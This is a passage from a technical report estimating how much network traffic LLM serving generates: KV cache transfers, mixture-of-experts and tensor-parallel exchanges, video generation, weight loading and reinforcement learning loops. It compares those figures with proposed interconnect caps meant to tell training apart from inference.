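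*Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) examines the largest set of records, covering more than 121 million model calls from four of Microsoft's workplace services. In Deep Research, an agent that searches company documents, the median context grew from about 9,800 tokens on the first call to 68,000 on the thirtieth. A cache supplied 80 per cent of all the context tokens in Deep Research, compared with 27 per cent in an ordinary chat service.

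The records also show which deployment (a particular installation of a model) answered each call. When two consecutive calls in Deep Research went to the same deployment, the second reused 88.9 per cent of its context on average. Reuse fell to 29.0 per cent when the same model answered from another deployment in the region, and to 23.5 per cent when it answered from another region. Apparently, the cache was usually not transferred and the new machines recomputed the context, which uses more processing but no bandwidth between deployments.

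Such moves made up only about 3 per cent of calls, and Arya and colleagues describe the result as an association because other differences between the calls might explain part of it. Still, it suggests that a large operator can serve agents without sending many caches between deployments. The records do not show how much cache traffic passed between servers within a deployment.

### Shared stores and network storage

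Agents often pause while a tool runs or a user reads, and their caches take up expensive GPU memory in the meantime. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined a day's records from three other agent services and found that sessions spent far more time idle than running. Microsoft does not disclose its models' designs, so Arya and colleagues estimated cache sizes from Llama 2 70B, which stores 328 KB per token. At that size, holding the caches of all open Deep Research sessions would take up to 502 TB, the entire memory of about 6,300 H100s. The models would be using those caches only 5.6 per cent of the time. Deleting caches after an hour idle would reduce this to 141 TB, and the share of calls that had to recompute their context would rise only from 4.07 to 4.53 per cent.

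An operator can also move idle caches to cheaper memory, and the location of that memory has a large effect on network traffic. Ayoub and colleagues used the ordinary memory of each GPU's own server. In a test with 400 paused conversations, their system restored caches at 22.4 GB/s, or 1.4 GB/s for each of the 16 prefill GPUs, and this data did not have to leave the server. Moonshot's Mooncake system instead pools the memory of many servers, so one server can use a cache held by another, and the transfer crosses the network.

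DeepSeek keeps KV caches on a network of solid-state drives. *DualPath*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at DeepSeek, reports that loading these caches has become the main bottleneck for agents. In the paper's longest set of recorded agent sessions, the average context was 32,700 tokens and each call added 429, so 98.7 per cent of the context came from storage. For DeepSeek-V3.2, this requires loading about 22 GB of cache for every 10^15 arithmetic operations. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the rate of Meta's GPUs in training, each GPU would need to load 8.8 GB of cache per second.

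The hardware could not deliver that much. Each server had eight GPUs and one 400 Gb/s card for the storage network:

- 400 Gb/s ÷ 8 bits per byte = 50 GB/s per server
- 50 GB/s ÷ 8 GPUs = 6.25 GB/s per GPU

Wu and colleagues found that the storage cards on the prefill servers were constantly at capacity while GPUs waited. The prefill servers then sent the complete caches to the decode servers over the other network, so each prefill server sent about as much data as it had received. DeepSeek's prefill servers therefore handled more traffic per GPU than the 1 to 3 GB/s of conventional training.

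DualPath increases the total further. It lets the decode servers, whose storage cards were mostly idle, also load caches and forward them to the prefill servers. This raised throughput by up to 1.87 times on large batches of agent tasks. Wu and colleagues ran the system on up to 1,152 GPUs.

The recorded sessions came from DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, not from paying users, and the tests replayed them without pausing for tools to finish. Such pauses would not necessarily reduce a busy service's traffic. Wu and colleagues point out that if pauses make each session longer, the same GPUs can handle proportionally more sessions at once. The operator would need more storage, but traffic at full load would stay about the same.

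This design complicates measurement in two ways. Caches arrive over the storage network, so a counter on the network between GPUs would miss half of the flow. DeepSeek also sends all data in or out of a GPU through that GPU's network card, even when the data is only moving to or from memory in the same server. This lets the card give urgent traffic priority, but a counter inside the card might include these local copies, which a counter on the cable would miss.

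Keeping prefill and decode in the same pod doesn't remove this traffic either, because caches from a store outside the pod would still cross its boundary.

### Ways to reduce the flow

The design of the attention layers has the largest proven effect. *Prefill-as-a-Service* reports a 36-fold reduction in cache size for Ring-2.5-1T, with latent attention contributing a factor of about 4.5 and the hybrid design a factor of about 8. But a regulator cannot assume that every operator will use such models, and not all of the newest models send less data. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses sparse attention, in which each new token attends to only part of the context. This reduces the arithmetic but not the cache the server has to load. Wu and colleagues calculate 13 to 36 GB of cache per 10^15 operations for V3.2, compared with 4.8 to 5.8 GB for the older V3.

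Compression could shrink the cache of an existing model. *AnchorKV* (Khalaf, Shamshoum and colleagues, 2026) stores some tokens exactly and describes each of the others by its similarity to one of them. On Llama 3.1 70B, a cache a twentieth of the normal size kept 99.3 per cent of the full cache's score on a long-context test. Sending the cache in this form would take about 16 KB per token. However, Khalaf and colleagues designed the method to save memory, and it compresses the cache only at the end of prefill, so a server could not start sending the compressed cache before then.

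Operators with fast networks now have little reason to compress the KV cache. Yoon and Yu cite research in which compression took more time than it saved on links faster than 50 to 110 Gb/s. An interconnect limit would give operators a reason to compress, so they may need less traffic under an agreement than they use now.

Selective transfer mostly changes the timing of the traffic. *SMARTGEN* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested cheap rented servers with a 25 Gb/s network, where sending the cache of a 48,000-token prompt took 6.5 times as long as prefill. Its system first sends the entries the model is most likely to need, and the second word of the answer appears up to 4.3 times sooner. It sends the rest when the network is idle, so the total number of bytes hardly changes. *OasisKV* (2026) leaves the full cache on the prefill machine or in remote memory and fetches parts as decode needs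 them. This avoids the large initial transfer but creates continuing traffic while the model writes. For short answers, total traffic could be much smaller.

### Which labs use this design

The evidence for Moonshot and DeepSeek is first-hand, because both describe their own systems. *Prefill-as-a-Service* calls the separation of prefill and decode the standard architecture for large-scale serving and says that Mooncake helped bring it into practice at Moonshot. DeepSeek has published the layout of its prefill and decode units. Alibaba's records show that it runs at least one application with this separation.

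There is less evidence about American labs. Li and colleagues mention in passing, citing another publication, that Google's Gemini uses the design in production. Microsoft's records show which deployment handled each call, but not how the servers within it divided the work. Ayoub and colleagues ran recorded sessions from Anthropic's Claude Code, but on their own cluster and with a different model. Anthropic charges a tenth of its normal input price for text that it reads from a cache, so it must keep some caches between requests, but the price is not evidence of where it keeps them or whether they cross a network.

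None of these studies describes how OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or xAI arrange their servers, but the main open-source serving programs, including vLLM, all support separation. An inspector should therefore expect to find it at any large operator, and ask to see how the caches move.

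## Traffic inside a model copy spread over many servers

A KV cache usually crosses the network once per request. If one model copy occupies several servers, they must also exchange activations in almost every layer for every input and output token. Training creates the same kind of traffic, because it runs text forward through the same layers. Training may therefore send little more traffic than inference, or even less, across a boundary that cuts through a model copy.

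Operators may spread a copy over many more servers than its weights need, as DeepSeek does with the 18-server decode units for its V3 model. DeepSeek's *Day 6*, an overview of its inference service from early 2025, explains why. Each mixture-of-experts layer in V3 has 256 experts and uses 8 per token, so an average expert handles only one token in 32, and small batches would waste most of a chip's capacity. With 144 GPUs working on one large batch, each GPU holds only a few experts, and each expert gets plenty of tokens. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) makes the same case for pooling chips and concludes that designers should now focus on fast interconnects and balancing the load between experts.

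### The path of one token

During decode, the GPU that stores a request's KV cache handles the attention part of each layer. A router then picks eight experts, most of them on other GPUs, and the rest of the layer takes three steps:

1. Dispatch: the GPU sends the token's list of activations to every GPU that holds a chosen expert.
2. Computation: each expert turns the list into a new one of the same length.
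3. Return: the experts' GPUs send their lists back, and the original GPU adds them up. Engineers call this step "combine".

The next layer does the same with a different choice of experts. For each token, therefore:

traffic per token = mixture-of-experts layers × experts per token × list length × (bytes sent + bytes returned per number)

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) supplies the inputs. The model has 61 layers, but the first three have no separate experts, which leaves 58. Each list has 7,168 numbers, which take one byte each on the way out and two on the way back:

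- 58 × 8 × 7,168 × 3 bytes = 10 MB per token

A token takes about two bytes as a token ID and 70 KB in the KV cache. Each GPU dispatches its own tokens and returns results for other GPUs' tokens, so on average it sends about 10 MB for each token it handles and receives the same amount.

### DeepSeek's service and its training run

DeepSeek has published the speed of both its service and its training on the same type of chip, the H800, but not byte counts for either. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links inside the server and the usual 50 GB/s network card for each GPU. The traffic figures below are calculated from those speeds rather than measured.

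For the service, DeepSeek gives averages over 24 hours in February 2025. Each server in the decode phase generated 14,800 tokens per second:

- 14,800 tokens/s ÷ 8 GPUs = 1,850 tokens/s per GPU
- 1,850 tokens/s × 10 MB = 18.5 GB/s per GPU

This speed comes from a full day of real use. The service generated 168 billion tokens and took in 608 billion. At the stated speeds, this work would occupy about 131 servers for decode and 95 for prefill. The total of 226 agrees with the average of 226.75 that DeepSeek reports.

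Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, give the speed of training. DeepSeek's 2,048 GPUs processed 272.8 billion tokens per day, or about 1,540 per second per GPU. Training sends fewer lists per layer than the service does. The router may choose experts on at most four servers, and each list travels only once to each server, where the fast internal links pass it on to the right GPUs. But training also has a backward pass, which sends gradients along the same routes at the same precision:

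- 58 × 4 × 7,168 × 3 bytes = 5 MB per token in the forward pass
- 5 MB × 2 = 10 MB per token in both passes
- 1,540 tokens/s × 10 MB = 15.4 GB/s per GPU

| | Serving (decode) | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Lists sent per token and layer | 8, one for each expert | up to 4, one for each server |
| Passes | forward | forward and backward |
| Expert traffic per token | 10 MB | up to 10 MB |
| Tokens per second per GPU | 1,850 | 1,540 |
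| Sent per GPU | 18.5 GB/s | up to 15.4 GB/s |

Both figures are approximate. About one eighteenth of a token's experts are on its own server, which would reduce serving traffic at the server edge to about 17.4 GB/s. In training, the token's own server can be one of the four. If the router used all eight servers in a group equally, this would happen half the time, and the training figure would fall to 13.5 GB/s.

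Other details would raise the serving figure. The model has a module that guesses one token ahead, and the full model then checks the guess. Zhao and colleagues report that 80 to 90 per cent of these guesses are right. Wrong guesses still create expert traffic, which would add 5 to 11 per cent to the figure if the whole service used the module. In an example calculation, Zhao and colleagues count nine experts and all 61 layers, which would give 21.8 GB/s. But the ninth is a shared expert that processes every token, and in the actual service each GPU has its own copy, so it causes no traffic.

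These corrections are too small to create a useful gap between training and inference. DeepSeek's inference sends roughly as much traffic out of a server as its training does, and probably a little more.

Gradient synchronisation doesn't help to separate training from inference either. A training step took 19.9 seconds, so even if each copy of the model had occupied only 128 GPUs, exchanging two-byte gradients would have averaged about 0.5 GB/s per GPU, a small addition to the 13 to 15 GB/s of expert traffic. The gradient exchange, which an interconnect limit is meant to block, would barely show in the total traffic measured at this boundary.

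DeepSeek uses up to 278 servers for inference at busy times and assigns some of them to research and training each night. An inspector who recorded only the average bytes leaving each server might not notice the change.

The prefill servers send similar amounts. A cache supplied 56.3 per cent of the incoming tokens, so each GPU processed about 4,000 new tokens per second. The traffic is up to 15 GB/s per GPU if each list travels at most once to each of the other three servers in a prefill unit, and about 30 GB/s if every expert gets its own copy.

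### Small messages and high averages

Other groups have served the same model on similar hardware at higher speeds. LMSYS, the organisation behind the open-source serving program SGLang, used 96 H100s. Its *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second per server. vLLM's developers reached 2,200 tokens per second per H200. At 10 MB per token, these speeds imply about 28 and 22 GB/s of traffic per GPU. The speeds are benchmark results at full load, so it makes sense that they exceed DeepSeek's daily average.

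Inference can produce heavy traffic even though each exchange between experts is small, because a GPU performs thousands of these exchanges per second. In Meta's description of its own software, Si and colleagues write that inference sends small to medium-sized messages, and that one exchange between experts moves only "a few MB".

DeepSeek's figures show how they add up. Its users received about 21 tokens per second, so a GPU generating 1,850 tokens per second was working on about 88 answers at once. DeepSeek splits such a batch into two halves of 44, so that one half can compute while the other communicates. If each answer gains one token per step:

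- dispatch: 44 tokens × 8 experts × 7,168 bytes = 2.5 MB
- return: twice as many bytes, or 5 MB
- 2 halves × 58 layers × 2 exchanges = 232 exchanges per step
- 232 exchanges × 21 steps per second = about 4,900 exchanges per second
- 4,900 × 3.8 MB on average = about 18.5 GB/s

Each exchange also divides into much smaller pieces, because a GPU sends 352 lists of 7 KB each to as many as 143 other GPUs. Si and colleagues point out that a server's main processor prepares the network requests one after another, which can take longer than sending the data. Their improved software cut the time to generate a token with Llama 4 Maverick, one of Meta's mixture-of-experts models, by 15 to 80 per cent, depending on the set-up. Meta developed the software partly to deploy Llama 4, which suggests that at least one large American company serves models across several servers, though Si and colleagues do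 not say how often.

An inspector therefore cannot rely on the size of individual transfers to recognise this traffic. Peak rates were also high in Zhao and colleagues' network tests, where each GPU sent more than 40 GB/s during these exchanges, close to the limit of its network card.

Traffic can also differ between GPUs in the same unit because some experts are used more than others, so a measurement from one server may not represent the rest. Developers train models to use their experts evenly, but according to vLLM, real requests can still overload some GPUs and leave others idle. DeepSeek keeps duplicates of 32 experts in each layer to even out the load.

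### Under a cap

A limit of 500 KB/s per GPU, which worked in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment, would make this kind of serving impractical because one token's expert traffic would take 20 seconds to transfer.

Operators could cut this traffic by about two thirds, but it would still be 12,000 times the limit. DeepSeek's service sends all expert traffic through the network cards. This leaves the GPUs free to compute, but a server may receive the same list several times. Sending each list once per server, as in training, would cut the total by at least half. Returning results at one byte per number instead of two would cut the remainder by a third. Together, these changes would reduce the traffic from 18.5 GB/s to about 6 GB/s.

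Stronger compression is possible in principle. Zhao and colleagues tested a number format that uses 8 or 10 bits and found that the 10-bit version preserved quality about as well as 16 bits. They did not adopt it because packing and unpacking the numbers could add 50 to 100 per cent to the communication time on current chips. They suggest building this step into future hardware. Even then, the format would reduce traffic only by a factor of about two.

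The boundary therefore has to enclose the whole copy. If a pod held only 128 of the 144 GPUs in DeepSeek's decode unit, about a ninth of the expert traffic would cross the boundary. Each GPU inside would send roughly 2 GB/s across it, which is in the middle of the range for conventional training. DeepSeek could shrink the unit to 128 GPUs with two experts each, which would leave room for one copy of each of the 256 experts but none of the duplicates. That seems a modest change for an agreement to require, and much better than a cap under which the service would count as a training run.

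### Inside a 72-GPU rack

Newer racks make it much easier to keep a model copy within one rack, because an operator can spread the model's experts over 72 GPUs without using the network cards. NVIDIA presents its GB200 rack as suited to the exchange of data between experts, and LMSYS (2025) describes a version of DeepSeek's communication library for systems that use only NVLink.

Operators have a strong reason to keep a model copy's traffic inside one rack, because the links there are faster. Zhao and colleagues calculated an upper limit for how fast DeepSeek-V3 could write one answer if communication were the only delay. The limit is 67 tokens per second with 50 GB/s network cards and about 1,200 with the 900 GB/s links in a GB200 rack, which move the same bytes 18 times faster. They stress that the higher figure is theoretical.

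Measured throughput supports this. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports that each GPU generated 13,386 tokens per second. At 10 MB of expert traffic per token, that implies 134 GB/s per GPU, more than twice what its network card could carry. The actual volume depends on the number format, but a set-up this fast would be very hard to run over the network between racks.

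This kind of serving is still common in 2026. According to SemiAnalysis, when DeepSeek released its V4 Pro model, vLLM and NVIDIA quickly provided a setup for GB200 racks that separated prefill from decode and spread experts over many GPUs.

Some copies now need only a small part of a rack. vLLM (2026) ran DeepSeek-R1, which is the same size as V3, on two GB300 GPUs by storing most of its weights as 4-bit numbers. A benchmark set-up in Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations* runs the smaller DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on eight GPUs of a Vera Rubin rack, with two prefill copies on two GPUs each and one decode copy on four. Each of these copies can fit in a single tray, so the expert traffic can stay inside the tray and only the KV caches have to leave it.

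The Vera Rubin set-up also guesses up to six tokens ahead. The full model checks every guess, so its internal traffic depends on the number of tokens it checks, including those it rejects. If it accepted half of the tokens it checked, each token of the answer would cause twice the expert traffic, while the request traffic stayed the same. An inspector who estimated internal traffic from the length of the answers would therefore underestimate it.

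Very large models could still be too big for one rack. If a copy needed two racks, with its experts divided evenly between them, about half of the expert traffic would travel between racks. At the GB200 speed above, that would be 67 GB/s per GPU, more than a 50 GB/s network card can carry. The operator would have to accept slower service or divide the model differently.

Vera Rubin relaxes that constraint. At the 16,400 tokens per second per GPU in NVIDIA's benchmark, a DeepSeek-sized model would produce about 164 GB/s of expert traffic per GPU if its experts were widely spread. If the copy were split over two racks, about half of that, 82 GB/s, would leave the rack, and each Vera Rubin GPU can send out up to 225 GB/s. The newest hardware makes it easier both to keep a copy inside one rack and to spread it over two. The racks of 576 GPUs that Cankaya expects would favour keeping the traffic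 inside, at least until models grow to fill them.

### Tensor and pipeline parallelism

Models without separate experts also create traffic inside a copy. GPUs using tensor parallelism combine their partial results twice per layer for every token the model writes, once after attention and once after the rest of the layer (Mirzaei and Mitra, 2026, *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference*).

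Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference*, derived formulas for the volume and checked them against recordings of small Llama models on H100s. The number and size of the messages matched their predictions. For the main part of tensor-parallel traffic, the formula is approximately:

bytes sent per GPU = 2 × layers × tokens × list length × bytes per number × 2(t − 1)/t

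Here t is the number of GPUs that share each layer. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B read a 128-token prompt and wrote a 128-token answer. With two GPUs, the full formula gives about 150 MB sent per GPU, while the prompt and answer together take up about half a kilobyte as token numbers. Almost all the messages came from decode, which needed 127 times as many exchanges as prefill because it writes one token at a time.

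A larger model shows how much depends on the method of division. Suppose an operator divides Llama 3.1 405B, with its 126 layers and 33 KB lists of activations, between two 8-GPU servers. At the 5,000 prompt tokens per second that Meta measured on 16 GPUs, the traffic from one server to the other would be:

- tensor parallelism across both servers: 252 × 33 KB × 5,000 tokens/s = 41 GB/s, or 5 GB/s per GPU
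- a pipeline with half the layers on each server: 33 KB × 5,000 tokens/s = 0.16 GB/s, or 20 MB/s per GPU

Xu and colleagues found that vLLM sends two lists per token between pipeline stages, which would double the pipeline traffic to about 40 MB/s. That would still be less than a hundredth of the tensor-parallel traffic, but a pipeline between servers sends far more data than the prompts and answers contain, and about 80 times the 500 KB/s limit.

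Operators have good reasons to keep tensor parallelism on the fastest links. Mirzaei and Mitra found that communication could account for 30 to 40 per cent of the time needed to generate an answer. Adding GPUs reduces the data each one sends per exchange, but not the number of exchanges, each of which has a fixed delay.

In older clusters, these delays usually limit tensor parallelism to the eight GPUs of one server. In a GB200 or Vera Rubin rack, it can extend to many more GPUs, with traffic passing between trays but staying inside the rack. Pipeline traffic is the most likely to leave the rack, because it is small and tolerates more delay. An operator with a model too large for one rack could put half the layers in each of two racks and send a few dozen megabytes per second per GPU between them, instead of tens of gigabytes.

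A cap could then be much lower than expert parallelism across racks would require, though still too high to slow low-communication training much.

### Attention and experts on different machines

Some designs go further and divide each layer between two groups of machines, one for attention and the KV caches and the other for the experts. The two parts need different things from a chip because attention mostly reads stored caches, while the experts do most of the arithmetic if enough tokens arrive together. Zhao and colleagues cite a proposal by Shaoyuan Chen and others to run the two parts on different types of hardware. DeepSeek's own service runs both on the same GPUs.

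The separation means that every token leaves the attention machines and comes back in every layer. With DeepSeek-V3's dimensions, there are two ways to send it:

- a separate list for each of the eight experts: 10 MB per token, as before
- one list per layer, which the expert machines pass on among themselves: 58 × 7,168 × 3 bytes = 1.2 MB per token

If the whole system were as fast as DeepSeek's service, at 1,850 tokens per second for each GPU in either group, the second method would still average 2.3 GB/s per GPU between the groups. That is in the range of conventional training, even though the second method sends less data than the first. The attention machines also receive twice as much as they send, because lists go out at one byte per number and return at two. Gradient synchronisation traffic is roughly equal in both directions, so separate counters for each direction might distinguish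 it from this inference traffic.

All of this traffic can stay within one 72-GPU rack if both groups are there. One attraction of the design is that the operator can use different kinds of chips for the two groups, but if those chips come in different racks, the traffic leaves the rack. Placing the groups at distant sites would make the service too slow, because writing 21 tokens per second leaves less than a millisecond for each of the 58 layers, including the computation and the transfers in both directions. This traffic is therefore a problem for limits at the edge of a rack or pod, not at the edge of a site.

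### One video on many GPUs

A video model such as Wan2.2 fits on a single GPU, so an operator who wants the most clips per hour can give each GPU its own clip, and the GPUs then exchange almost no data. But a user waits about 110 seconds for a five-second clip at the speed of NVIDIA's throughput benchmark, compared with 5.7 seconds when a 72-GPU rack works on one clip at a time.

To work on one clip together, the GPUs can divide its 19,320 positions among themselves. In each layer, however, attention compares every position with every other. The GPUs therefore exchange three lists per position before attention (a query, a key and a value) and one list afterwards. The 14-billion-weight version of Wan2.2 has 40 layers and lists of 5,120 numbers. At two bytes per number and 20 passes:

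- 19,320 positions × 4 lists × 5,120 numbers × 2 bytes = 0.79 GB per layer
- 0.79 GB × 40 layers × 20 passes = 633 GB per clip
- 633 GB ÷ 5.7 s ÷ 72 GPUs = 1.5 GB/s per GPU

The compressed clip is about 3 MB, so the GPUs exchange roughly 200,000 times as much data as the user receives. They also generate about as much traffic as conventional training does.

The result depends heavily on how the model is built and run. Models often run each pass twice, once with the user's prompt and once without, which would double the traffic. If each position in the representation were half as wide and half as high, there would be about four times as many positions, and four times the traffic if the clip still took 5.7 seconds. A simpler method, in which every GPU collects the keys and values for the entire clip, would require about 55 GB/s per GPU. Longer clips could lower the traffic per second, because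 doubling the length doubles the data to exchange but roughly quadruples the arithmetic for attention, so the GPUs spend more time computing between exchanges.

In a cluster of 8-GPU servers, any group of more than eight GPUs would send this traffic through the network cards. A 72-GPU rack keeps the traffic inside, and for now there is little reason to use more than one rack for a clip. The 72 GPUs finished only about 19 times sooner than a single GPU would at the throughput benchmark's speed, so using the whole rack for one clip already sacrifices roughly three quarters of its output to shorten the wait. Live video could make that sacrifice worthwhile for many more users. A limit on traffic leaving the rack would allow such a service, but a limit on traffic leaving each server would force an operator with older servers to offer slower clips.

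## Moving weights and generating training data

Prompts, KV caches and activations cross the network when a model answers a request. Operators also send weights across it when they start a new copy of a model, replace one version with another, or train a model by reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, they may send weights every few minutes to machines that otherwise do the same work as a serving cluster.

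### Loading a model

A current large model takes up roughly 800 GB. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and that its files total 805 GB. That averages half a byte per weight. Llama 3.1 405B takes up almost the same space at two bytes per weight.

| Connection | Speed | Time to move 805 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart's limit for a pod | 125 KB/s | 75 days |
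| Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit for a server | 1 MB/s | 9 days |
| Lucid Computing's limit for a rack | 125 MB/s | 1.8 hours |
| One 100 Gb/s link | 12.5 GB/s | 64 seconds |
| One 400 Gb/s network card | 50 GB/s | 16 seconds |
| Eight such cards, as in an 8-GPU server | 400 GB/s | 2 seconds |

Scher and Thiergart calculated the 75-day figure for Llama and concluded that chips under their limit would be unusable without an exception for loading.

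Software often causes more delay than the network. Zhu and colleagues tested existing loading programs on a tray of four GB300 GPUs. Loading took 45 to 67 seconds even when the weights were already in the tray's ordinary memory. The link from that memory to the GPUs could have moved each GPU's share in 1.2 seconds, but the programs were copying tens of thousands of separate blocks of numbers. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem on another make of chip, where reloading a model of only 30 billion weights took 74 seconds.

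Average traffic depends on the model's size and how often the operator loads it. The next table assumes that all 805 GB come from outside the boundary on each load. The four-GPU column matches the set-up that Zhu and colleagues tested.

| Frequency | Data per hour | Per GPU, one copy on 4 GPUs | Per GPU, one copy on 128 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a day | 34 GB | 2.3 MB/s | 73 KB/s |
| Once an hour | 805 GB | 56 MB/s | 1.7 MB/s |
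| Every five minutes | 9.7 TB | 670 MB/s | 21 MB/s |

Loading a model's weights just once a day can move more data than sending its answers. In NVIDIA's benchmark of DeepSeek-R1, each GPU generated 16,400 tokens per second. Four GPUs running at that rate all day would produce about 11 GB of token IDs, while loading the weights once would move 70 times as much data. A copy of the model on four GPUs that reloaded its weights every five minutes would receive nearly as much data as conventional training sends.

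These averages are too high for many real loads, because the weights often start inside the boundary. An operator can keep them in a server's ordinary memory or on its drives, so that loading them sends nothing over the network. Zhu and colleagues built a system that copies a running model from tray to tray over the rack's internal links, and it filled all the receiving trays in about 0.32 seconds. A counter at the edge of one of those trays would have recorded almost 900 GB coming in, but none of that traffic would have crossed the edge of the rack.

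### How often operators load weights

Operators add copies of a model when demand rises and remove them when it falls. DeepSeek moves servers from inference to research and training each night, so it presumably has to reload its serving model on them about once a day. *DeepServe* (2025) describes a serving platform that can load a new copy's weights from the server's own memory or drive, or broadcast them from a copy that is already running. Only the broadcast creates traffic between servers.

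Demand also changes from second to second. In one five-minute window of a Microsoft record, the busiest second had 4.2 times the average number of requests, according to *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Reloading takes tens of seconds, too long to follow such peaks, so operators keep enough copies running for the busiest moments. This leaves much of the chips' computing capacity unused. When Gao and colleagues replayed a day of production traffic on eight GPUs, the chips used 18.9 per cent of their capacity on average. If loading took less than a second, it would be worthwhile to add and remove copies much more often, which would increase the traffic from weights.

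Sharing GPUs among several models also means loading weights more often. An operator with many rarely used models can unload one when it is idle and load it again at the next request. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller relative of V4-Pro, takes up 149 GB. If four GPUs switched between models of that size every five minutes and fetched each one over the network, each GPU would receive an average of 124 MB/s. But a server with 2 TB of ordinary memory could store 13 such models and switch between them without using the network.

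Loading new versions of a model usually adds little network traffic. With one release a month, loading an 805 GB model split across four GPUs would average less than 80 KB/s per GPU.

### Adapters

Many customers want their own version of a model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) makes this cheaper by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small add-on, called an adapter. The adapter has two thin matrices for each large weight matrix, and their product is added to the large matrix as a correction. A 16,384 by 16,384 matrix has 268 million weights. If the thin matrices have a width of 16, a common choice, they have 524,288 weights together, 512 times fewer.

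If the same ratio held for all of Llama 3.1 405B, an adapter would take up about 1.6 GB instead of 810 GB. Sending it into a rack would take 13 seconds under Lucid Computing's limit and three and a half hours under Scher and Thiergart's. A copy of the model on 16 GPUs that fetched a different adapter every minute would receive about 1.6 MB/s per GPU. That is far less traffic than reloading the model would create, but well above that of a text service that sends token numbers.

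Training an adapter also needs much less communication than training the full model, because the copies exchange gradients only for the adapter. In the Llama example, traffic would fall from 1 GB/s per GPU to about 2 MB/s. The chips skip the gradient calculations for the fixed weights, which shortens each step by about a third and raises the traffic to 3 MB/s. Fine-tuning often uses smaller batches than pretraining, which would raise the traffic further.

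A limit of 500 KB/s per GPU would therefore slow this kind of training about sixfold, compared with at least 2,000-fold for conventional pretraining. How much that matters depends on what adapters can achieve. Developers normally use them to adjust a finished model, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether similar methods could be used for pretraining.

### The reinforcement learning loop

Reinforcement learning alternates between inference and training:

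1. Generating machines run the current model on a set of tasks and produce rollouts, often 8 or 16 for each task.
2. A program or another model scores each rollout. For a coding task, the score may depend on whether the software passes its tests.
3. Training machines calculate gradients that make high-scoring outputs more likely, and update the weights.
4. The training machines send the new weights to the generating machines, and the loop starts again.

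Generation usually takes most of the time. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for three workloads at Moonshot AI, where the same GPUs handle generation, training and weight updates in turn. For one, Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, generation took 87 per cent of the time, training 10 per cent and weight updates 3 per cent. For another, a 72-billion-weight model that also processes images, the shares were 63, 31 and 6 per cent. Gao and colleagues found that generation took more than 70 per cent of the time in their tests.

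The share of GPUs doing inference can be different when generation and training run on separate GPUs. *fabric-lib* (2025) describes a set-up with 256 GPUs for training and 128 for generation, so only a third were doing inference.

The machines that generate training data use the same software as commercial inference services, and their traffic includes the same flows. For example, Moonshot's system uses a KV cache pool adapted from Mooncake to move half-finished rollouts to less busy machines.

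### One run in detail

The flows are easiest to see in a small run. In *FlashNext-RL*, Yao and He (2026) trained a model with 125 billion weights on software engineering tasks. They used one server for training and three for generation, each with eight B200 GPUs. A step took 1,344 seconds (about 22 minutes) on average, during which the system collected about 1,400 rollouts and trained on roughly 1,000 of them.

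After every step, each generating server received the full set of updated weights:

- weights received: 260 GB ÷ 1,344 s ÷ 8 GPUs = 24 MB/s per GPU
- training data sent back: 37 GB ÷ 1,344 s ÷ 24 GPUs = 1.1 MB/s per GPU
- newly generated text, as two-byte token numbers: 17,100 tokens/s × 2 bytes ÷ 24 GPUs = 1.4 KB/s per GPU

The training data takes up much more space than the text because of a technique called router replay. The inference and training programs differ slightly in their arithmetic, so they sometimes choose different experts for the same token, which makes training less reliable. The generating machines therefore record their choices, at 960 bytes per token, and the training machines repeat them. With router replay, the generating GPUs send more than twice the 500 KB/s limit that worked in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls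 prompts and responses "lightweight", which is true of the text without these records.

Each weight update took 18.6 seconds on average, including preparing and loading the weights, and the machines stopped generating during that time. During the update, each generating GPU received an average of about 1.7 GB/s, in the middle of the range for conventional training. Averaged over five minutes, the rate would be about 110 MB/s, and over the whole step it was 24 MB/s. Some systems spread the transfer out. *WeightBridge* (2026), for example, describes a mode in which generation continues while the new weights arrive in the background.

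No gradients left the training server, because it held the only copy of the model being trained. If Yao and He had divided the training between two servers, each with its own copy, each server would have sent about 250 GB of 16-bit gradients per step, nearly as much data as the weights. If a step still took 22 minutes, the traffic would have averaged 23 MB/s per GPU, about a fortieth of the rate in the Llama pretraining example, where the copies synchronised every six seconds.

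An interconnect limit therefore does little to restrict even the training part of reinforcement learning, because the training may synchronise so rarely that its gradients cause only moderate traffic. All 32 GPUs would also fit in one of Scher and Thiergart's pods of 128, and neither the weights nor the gradients would then leave the pod.

### Larger models and more frequent updates

ByteDance's production runs are much larger. Ye and colleagues, some of whom work there, write that these runs send a terabyte or more of weights to thousands of GPUs, typically "every few to tens of minutes". If each copy of the model is spread across 32 GPUs, as Kimi K2 was in Moonshot's tests, a 1 TB update every 5 to 30 minutes averages 17 to 104 MB/s per GPU. Traffic increases further when GPUs fail or a cloud provider takes them back for another customer, because they have to fetch the weights again when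 they restart.

Fast weight updates cause high peaks in network traffic. The system in *fabric-lib* updates a trillion-weight model in 1.3 seconds, with each weight stored in one byte on the 128 GPUs that generate training data. Even if those GPUs shared a single copy of the model, each would receive about 6 GB/s during the transfer, twice the upper figure for conventional training.

Some operators have slower networks between their training and generating machines. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that sending a full trillion-weight model between two of Amazon's cloud regions took 87.5 minutes. Such delays have encouraged developers to send only the weights that changed.

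### Sending only the changes

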